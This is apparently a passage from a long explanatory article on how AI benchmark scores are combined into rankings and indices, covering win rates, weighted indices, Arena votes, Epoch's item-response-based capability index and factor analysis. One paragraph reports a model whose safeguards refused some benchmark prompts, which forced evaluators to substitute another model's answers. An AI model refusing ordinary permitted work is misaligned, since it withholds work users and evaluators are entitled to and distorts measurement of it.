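Zhang and Hardt measured how often rankings change in practice, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. They scored the diversity of each suite of tests from 0, if all its tests rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. For eleven suites that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the combination of weaker models whose inclusion would most change their order. In more than half of the suites, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the list. More diverse suites tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order.

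Adding models can't change how existing models rank by mean raw score, so the researchers used a different test for seven suites that rank models this way. They replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on a test without changing their expected order. In the example, doing this to 60% of the easy and medium questions would cut A's combined lead on those tests from 35 points to 14, so B would win with its 16-point lead on the hard test. The correlation with diversity was even stronger here, at 0.96. In OpenLLM, a varied suite with a diversity of 0.82, the worst case reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. In SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests with a diversity of 0.13, it reversed 12%.

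These are worst cases, found by a search that could randomise up to 99% of a test's answers. Zhang and Hardt call such changes "irrelevant", but randomising that many answers practically removes the test. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs in OpenLLM fell to 13%. Some trade-off is also inevitable, because changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if the tests rank them differently. The measurements still show how much some popular rankings depend on weights that nobody chose carefully.

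Win rates are harder to rig than arithmetic means, which partly makes up for their instability. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it first. In BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tests, the median across 4,507 models was 22 tests under win rates and 13 under the arithmetic mean. In the example, if D memorised the hard test and scored 100 on it, its arithmetic mean would rise to 60, ahead of every other model. But its win rate would be only 3 in 9, and it would need to memorise a second test to rank first on that measure.

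### The choice of tests decides the winner

Whichever method an evaluator uses, the ranking can depend on which tests are included. Without the medium test, B overtakes A on the arithmetic mean, 50 to 49.5. Dehghani and colleagues call this dependence the benchmark lottery. They compared about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and found that the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. In Long Range Arena, which tests how efficiently models handle long inputs, removing one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they list. Many of the SuperGLUE models were closely related, so some of the changes in winner there probably reflect small gaps and noise rather than real differences in what the tasks measure.

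Near-duplicate tests distort an average in a less visible way. If an evaluator adds two near-copies of the hard test, B wins on the arithmetic mean, 38 to 35.4. Dehghani and colleagues found an example in VTAB, a suite of 19 vision tasks. Two of the tasks, counting objects and judging distances, use the same set of computer-generated pictures, so those pictures count twice.

As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which sets the weights through a game between two imaginary players. One picks models to maximize the score, the other picks tests to minimize it, and both can mix their choices. The weights are the mix of tests at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching. With the four models' rescaled scores, the medium test gets two-thirds of the weight, the hard test one-third and the easy test none, and A and B tie at 66.7. Adding copies of the hard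 test doesn't change the result, because the copies share its one-third.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for 54 Atari video games. The best programs had seemed to surpass human players, but here they tied for first place. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

However, the weights depend on which models are in the comparison, and small changes in the scores can cause large changes in the weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge models on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, just as it leaves out the easy test here. The method also has no way to give important tasks more weight. This is a serious drawback for an index meant to reflect useful work, because the tasks that separate the best models may not be the ones that matter to users.

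### A weighted index: Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by judgement. The index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights below for version 5.0.1.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
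|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across office software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, command-line tasks in science (15%); CritPt v2, problems with numerical, symbolic or coded answers (10%) |
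| General | AA-Omniscience, open questions with credit for not making up answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, knowledge and reasoning questions (10%) |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, the same as solving five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but no experiment established that equivalence. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change earlier scores the way C and D did in the example.

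In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published two versions of its index within days of each other, and they ranked the leading models differently. The first, on 4 September, dropped the doctoral-level science test GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, but Astra led on GDP.pdf by 33.2% to 26.2%. The next version added AutomationBench-AA and a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, and the two models tied at 53. Astra's lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four points to six.

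The scores are rounded, so one model may still have been slightly ahead. The changes also affected the whole scale. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on 6 August with a score of 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but a month later it scored 51. A chart that joined the two figures would show a 12-point decline caused largely, if not entirely, by harder tests. An index like this can compare models at one date, but measuring a trend over time requires scoring the older models on the same version of the index.

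### A leaderboard of human votes

Arena, the website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous replies, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, treating each vote as a match between two AI models. An AI model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena shows some models more often than others and reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings.

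Rating differences between top models can be tiny. In sample results that LMArena published with its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 was rated 1,079 and DeepSeek-R1 1,074, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. Even if the five-point gap were exact, voters would prefer o3 only 50.7% of the time.

Visitors determine the weights in this system by what they happen to ask, since a vote about a poem counts as much as a vote about a computer program. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from some of its ordinary chat sessions, which tend to have longer, harder requests and more coding. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for each bias.

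*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting companies test models privately and report only selected scores, for giving some developers much more data than others, and for removing models without notice. Selective reporting inflates ratings even if nobody cheats. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, each rated with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes only the best result, that rating will be about 8 points too high on average.

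Arena's April 2026 rules still allow companies to test several versions anonymously, but a rating from such a test counts as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes, which should remove the inflation. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The rules do less about unequal access to data. Arena gives companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more versions can learn more about what Arena's visitors like.

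### Missing scores

All these methods work best when every model has taken every test, which is rare. Suppose B never took the easy test. Its average over the other two is 35, below C's average of 38.3 over all three, although B beats C on both tests they share. An evaluator could drop the easy test for everyone, but with hundreds of models and dozens of tests, dropping every test with a missing score might leave almost none. When Zhang and Hardt measured diversity, they filled in missing scores from models with similar results, and they acknowledge that this may have made their estimates less accurate.

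A refusal creates a similar gap. Claude Fable 5's safeguards caused it to refuse some prompts when evaluators used it through Anthropic's API. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators could count these refusals as failures or pass the prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis used Opus 4.8's answers for about 8% of tasks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 60 on this basis and Opus 4.8 a score of 56. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those tasks as on the rest, counting them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by roughly 4.5 points, enough to eliminate its lead. Item response models can estimate a model's capability from whichever tests it took, but they don't determine how evaluators should treat a refusal.

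## Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory handles both missing scores and tests of unequal difficulty. Statisticians in education often have to compare students who took different exams, so they estimate the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together from the same results. A student who got 60% on a hard exam can then rank above one who got 80% on an easy exam, if enough other students took both exams.

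A common version, the two-parameter model, uses this formula:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function again, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. A question gives the most information about students whose ability is close to its difficulty. The information in one answer is a²P(1 − P), where P is the student's chance of answering correctly, so an answer from a student with a 95% chance carries about a fifth as much information as one from a student with a 50% chance.

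### The Rosetta Stone formula

Ho and colleagues, three of whom work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the project, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b (the capability at which the expected score is 50%), and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which replaces the discrimination. The formula sets every benchmark's floor at 0% and its ceiling at 100%, which is wrong for four-option tests and for tests with faulty questions. Epoch AI's current index partly corrects for this by rescaling scores from the first version of FrontierMath to allow for the faulty problems, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Since 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 have errors, dividing by the remaining 57% would turn a score of 50% into 88%.

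Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
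| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Scores of 20% and 80% correspond to x = −1.39 and x = 1.39, which are 2.77 apart. Dividing 2.77 by each benchmark's slope gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

The same arithmetic shows how many ECI points a percentage point is worth on each benchmark, whereas with averages the evaluator has to judge what a percentage point is worth. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth 0.5 ECI points on WeirdML and 0.2 on ARC-AGI. At 95% on ARC-AGI, it is worth about 1 ECI point.

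Neither slope is better in general. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of writing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are about equally hard, the test measures precisely, but only within a narrow range of capability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range, but its results are noisier because only a few questions suit any one model.

### Linking models with no test in common

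The formula can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scores below come from data that Epoch AI published for an early version of the index. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains much harder contest problems.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | no score | 87% |

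If we assume for simplicity that both tests have a slope of 1, the distance between a model's capability and a test's difficulty is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's score on that test. GPT-4o mini is 2.3 units above the difficulty of GSM8K and 2.6 below that of OTIS, so OTIS is 4.9 units harder than GSM8K. Llama 2-70B is 0.8 units above GSM8K. GPT-5 is 1.9 units above OTIS, so it is 6.8 above GSM8K and about 6 above Llama 2-70B. On any one test with this slope, GPT-5's odds of success would be nearly 400 times Llama 2-70B's.

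The estimated gap can change with the model used to link the two tests. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% and 3%, which also implies a gap of about 6 units, but the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% and 1%, which implies 8. Scores near zero make poor links because one lucky answer can change the implied gap so much. The actual method uses all the links at once and estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. It placed Llama 2-70B at 117 and GPT-5 at 150.

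A link between two tests is also misleading if the model scored on both is unusually good at one of them. If GPT-4o mini had memorised some of the GSM8K answers, GSM8K would look too easy relative to OTIS, and GPT-5's estimated lead over Llama would be too large.

Chains can run through several models and tests, but a break would leave two separate scales with no way to convert between them. This is one reason to keep saturated tests in the data. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the launch announcement with the discussion below it, lists GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande among the old benchmarks in the index. The method could have included models from before 2023, but Epoch left them out because it had too few scores for them.

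### Fitting 255 unknowns to 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This averages roughly seven scores per model and 35 per benchmark. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models received implausibly high or low ones. The scores for most benchmarks came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

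The unknowns are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so every predicted score is initially 50%. It then adjusts all the values together to minimise the sum of the squared errors, which takes seconds. If a model scores 60% instead of the predicted 50%, the error adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum. Raising the model's capability would reduce this error but would also raise its predicted scores on every other benchmark it took. Lowering the benchmark's difficulty would also reduce the error, but it would raise the predicted scores of every other model that took the benchmark.

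The fit also includes a small penalty for large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full expression for the original version of the index:

sum of (predicted − observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all α², D² and C²)

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the multiplier is about 0.0004. A difficulty of 5 then adds 0.01 to the total, as much as a single prediction that is wrong by 10 percentage points. The penalty therefore has little effect on values that the scores determine well, but it stops poorly determined values from drifting towards infinity.

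### Fixing the zero point and the unit

The scores alone cannot determine all 255 values. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if we halve every capability and difficulty and double every slope. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Fixing one zero point and one unit by convention solves it and leaves 253 values to estimate.

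Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, as their anchor and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the estimated capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

The ECI has two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

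The capabilities above give GPT-4 a score of 130 + 20 × (1.60 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81), or 125. An early version of the index gave it 125.7. Like Celsius, the scale has two arbitrary fixed points, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The gaps between models can still be compared. For example, o1-mini, with a capability of 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because it always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor (2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI). This assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well. It's therefore unclear from the data which curve is right, and the choice affects the spacing between models, especially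 those with very high or very low scores.

The ranking of models is more robust than the spacing between them, but calculating a rate from an index requires both to be right. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar index from 4,605 scores to measure how fast AI prices fall after accounting for quality. Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. However, it changed the spacing enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points a year.

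### The Bayesian version of the index

The original ECI gave each model a single best estimate. Epoch AI calculated a range around it by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the scores. For OpenAI's o1, it reported 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry replaced this procedure with a Bayesian analysis in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The analysis starts with a prior, a description of how plausible each value is before the data come in, and updates it with the scores. The result is a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope.

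Epoch AI uses loose priors. It treats all capabilities and difficulties between −50 and 50 as equally plausible on the raw scale, before conversion to ECI points. Slopes must be positive and have a typical value of 1. Epoch AI assumes nothing about how a model's capability depends on its release date, developer or training compute.

A larger change concerns noise. Under least squares, an error of 10 percentage points counts the same on every benchmark and at every score. The new version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range between 0 and 1. It estimates a separate noise level, σ_b, for each benchmark (not to be confused with the logistic function σ), so noisy benchmarks have less influence. The scatter also shrinks near the ends of the scale:

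standard deviation of a score = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the score the logistic formula predicts. The table gives an example for a benchmark with a σ_b of 10 percentage points. The last two columns show the approximate error in a capability estimated from that score alone, calculated as the scatter divided by the steepness of the curve.

| Expected score | Scatter of scores | Error with slope 0.08 | Error with slope 0.21 |
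|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 percentage points | 5 ECI points | 1.9 ECI points |
| 90% | 6 percentage points | 8 ECI points | 3.2 ECI points |
| 99% | 2 percentage points | 25 ECI points | 10 ECI points |

The assumption about scatter matters a lot for the strongest models. *A benchmark is a sensor* assumes constant noise, and finds that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. If the noise shrank according to the formula above, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7 instead of 4. The post notes that real scores scatter less near the ends of the score range than constant noise implies.

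The computer draws thousands of complete sets of values from the joint distribution. A model's ECI is the average of its capability across these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which its capability is higher. In a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

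Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for these probabilities, because some errors affect both models. The two anchor models' scores are fixed by definition, so any uncertainty about the distance between them shows up in the other models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the estimated distance between the anchors were 5% too short, that score would be about 2 points too high, but so would the scores of the models closest to it. Uncertainty about this distance therefore widens these models' intervals without affecting their order.

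The probabilities also don't account for uncertainty about the formula or the choice of benchmarks. Earlier in the autumn, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. The 99% probability applies to the index's mix of tests, so a programmer could still reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

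Lee gave Astra's score as 166, and by November it was 169. Such shifts are normal because every update refits all the values together. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can change slightly even when its own results have not. This means new models can affect how old ones compare, which is also a weakness of win rates.

The beta distribution cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records them as 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Under the formula, with a σ_b of 10 percentage points, recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% would triple how strongly it favours an expected score of 97% over one of 95%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, those two expected scores are 2.5 ECI points apart. The choice matters most for frontier models because they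 get the most perfect scores. However, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, so no model's ECI score depends entirely on results near 0% or 100%.

### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues checked their fit by comparing predicted and actual scores on each benchmark. They used R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures make the fit look somewhat better than it is, because the predicted scores were also used for fitting and the benchmarks with the least data were left out.

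Across all benchmarks, R² was 0.86. This is higher partly because predicting that models do worse on hard tests than on easy ones raises R². The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. On a test with hundreds of questions, chance alone would produce a standard error of only 2 or 3 points, so most of the error must come from something else, such as differences in test settings or models that are unusually good at one kind of task.

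Individual models can score far from the curve. In early data from Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning, o3-mini at medium effort and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash all had an ECI of 138.6. They scored 40%, 64% and 73% respectively on OTIS Mock AIME. The shaded bands on Epoch's chart for this benchmark show the uncertainty in the average score at a given ECI, so a single model can easily fall outside them.

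The pattern of prediction errors suggests that capability has more than one dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken.

### Benchmarks that no model can pass yet

The difficulty of a very hard benchmark is much less certain than that of a benchmark that some models pass. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark. If the slope is 0.21, the difficulty is 169. If the slope is 0.08, the difficulty is 199. A second model with an ECI of 155 would score about 5.5% in the first case and 3% in the second. If the benchmark has 50 tasks, the standard error of a score in that range is nearly 3 percentage points, so the second model's score would do little to distinguish the two difficulties.

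Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of benchmarks on which every model scores zero. Such a benchmark must be well beyond all the models, but the scores put almost no upper limit on its difficulty, because under least squares a difficulty far beyond the models fits almost as well as one twice as far away. This hardly affects the estimates for current models, since a test that every model fails provides little information about which is best. But a forecast based on the overestimated difficulty would give too late a date for the first model to pass.

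### Averages instead of single questions

Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, while the Rosetta Stone method uses only the average score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues used averages because question-by-question results are unavailable for many benchmarks. This let them cover more benchmarks, and a wider range of difficulty, than earlier applications of the theory to language models.

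The least-squares method gives every benchmark score the same weight, whether it comes from fifty questions or thousands. The weight of a set of questions therefore depends on how its creators group them. If they split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method counts it twice, even though there is no new data.

The Bayesian version should reduce this problem. A score on half a benchmark has twice the random variance, so if chance were the only source of noise, the two halves together would have about the same weight as the original. However, a model trained heavily on that type of question would do unexpectedly well on both halves, and the formula would count this as two independent pieces of evidence. Epoch avoids one obvious case of double counting by using only the score from the newer version when a model has taken both versions of a FrontierMath benchmark.

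An average score can also hide how difficulty varies across a benchmark's questions. Suppose half of the questions have a difficulty of 120, half have a difficulty of 160, and all have a slope of 0.3. A model with a capability of 130 would score 48% and one with a capability of 150 would score 52%, because both solve nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones. A single logistic curve cannot reproduce this plateau. Question-by-question results would show it, along with any questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which may have faulty answer keys.

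### Taking each model's best result

Many models have several scores on the same benchmark because they were run at different levels of reasoning effort or hosted by different companies. Epoch AI uses the highest score among results with the same model name and release date, aiming to measure the upper end of what each model can do. Ho and colleagues did the same with scores from different test settings.

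As with Arena's private tests, the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. With standard errors of 3 percentage points, it is too high by an average of 1.7 points for two equally good settings and 3.1 points for four. Models that evaluators test more often, which are likely to be the most prominent ones, therefore get a small advantage.

A model's best results may also come from different settings on different benchmarks. In the early data from Epoch AI, o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath at medium effort but 17% at high effort. Taking the highest score on each benchmark can therefore describe a combination of results that no single setting gives. But keeping the settings separate can produce odd rankings. GPT-5 did better at high effort than at medium effort on both FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, yet its ECI was slightly lower at high effort (149.6 against 150). Results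 on other benchmarks must account for this, and the two settings may not have had scores on the same ones. Combining settings gives each model more scores and makes such oddities less likely.

Developers can introduce a similar bias by publishing only their best benchmark results. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from nine benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported a score and from ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, or about 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could also have missed a real bias of that size.

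## Whether one number is enough

The single-axis formula describes each model's capability with one number, although Claude and Gemini models depart from its predictions in different directions. Psychologists have argued about a similar simplification since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain this. Researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to language models and found anywhere from one to eight dimensions.

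### Principal components and factors

These methods start from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no such relationship. The table uses correlations from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), which compared 591 models. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. "MMLU maths" combines questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics. The last two columns are calculated from the correlations.

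| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K | MMLU maths | Weight in first component | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| WinoGrande | 0.95 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | −0.54 |
| MMLU maths | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.49 | −0.47 |

Principal component analysis rescales the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

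The four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4. The first component accounts for 3.18 of this, or 80%, and the second for 0.58, or 15%. The first is close to a plain average, while the second contrasts the two language tests with the two mathematics tests. A model one standard deviation above average on all four tests scores 2.0 on the first component and about 0 on the second. A model one standard deviation above average in language and one below in mathematics scores about 0 on the first and 2.0 on the second.

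A large first component is mostly another way of saying that the correlations are high. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Four unrelated tests would give 25%. The average correlation in the table is 0.73, which gives 80%.

Factor analysis instead assumes that unobserved factors produce the scores. With one factor, the formula is:

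score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder covers whatever is specific to the test, including measurement error. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis in effect sets this remainder to zero, so a test's formatting quirks can end up in the estimated capabilities. The percentages also differ in meaning, because principal component analysis divides up all the variance, while factor studies often divide up only the variance the tests share.

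Researchers must then decide how many components or factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with a variance above 1, the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis keeps those with a larger variance than random data of the same shape would produce. In the table, Kaiser's rule would discard the second component, even though it separates language from mathematics cleanly.

### From one factor to eight

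In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together, the factors explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which a single general ability would not explain. The sample of models was small for so many tasks and the statistical fit was poor, although a Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way.

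Ilić and Gignac used far more models and found a strong general factor. The correlations between their twelve tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. But nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, and none involved images. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow set may have inflated the result. Even with these tests, a single factor fitted poorly, so they added a second one for knowledge and reading.

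The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were positively correlated, so one could describe the same data as a general factor with narrower abilities beneath it.

The smaller dimensions can still be useful. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component, which they interpreted as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variance. Adding the second and third, which they interpreted as reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97%. They used such components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming ability mattered most for the prediction.

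Newer studies still disagree about the number of factors, partly because they use different rules to decide how many to keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) kept eight, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. Kearns kept five, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

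The size of the largest factor also depends on how researchers prepare the scores. In Kearns's data, the largest factor explained 72% of the common variance, but it split into two factors, with 41% and 37%, when Kearns first converted the scores to units of capability by reversing the logistic curve. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

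### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The first component, with positive weights on the benchmarks, explained about half the variance. The second was borderline significant under parallel analysis.

Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well at agentic tasks, such as office work, operating a desktop computer and running a factory in the game Factorio, but poorly on video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. When Burnham showed this list to a colleague, the colleague replied, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ordinary coding benchmarks were not among those with the largest weights, although people sometimes describe Claudiness as skill at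 coding.

Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled the gaps using the five most similar models, so a component this small could be partly an artefact of that method. But other evidence supports a lasting difference between developers. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares models' general ECI scores with their scores on versions of the index built from one subject's benchmarks. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software engineering version than on the general index. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

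### How well a single index predicts

The best argument for a single index is that it predicts most scores well. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a good guide to its rank in coding.

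Zhu tested prediction more directly, using 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear with linear methods, but the average predicted better than the factors with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The extra factors also helped predict most of the other eight benchmarks, so they were not specific to professional work.

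One number therefore works almost as well as several for roughly predicting an untested score. It is less useful for choosing between two leading models for a particular job, because their overall scores are close and they may differ mostly in the smaller dimensions.

### Better at everything, or just newer?

A single number can predict benchmark scores well even if no single underlying ability produces them. Newer models tend to be larger and trained on more data with better methods, so they beat older models on almost every test. This alone makes scores on different tests correlate in a sample that mixes old and new models.

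Suppose that five skills are unrelated among models released at the same time, but that each improves with release date, which accounts for 60% of the variance in its scores. Every pair of tests would then have a correlation of 0.6, and the first component would explain 68% of the variance. An analyst could easily mistake that component for a general ability. The assumed 60% is within the range that Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on five well-known benchmarks.

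Model size could have the same effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. All three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study also rose with size.

One check is to predict each score from the model's release date or size, subtract the prediction and analyse what is left. Krakauer, Zhu and Kearns all did this.

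| Study | Sample | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
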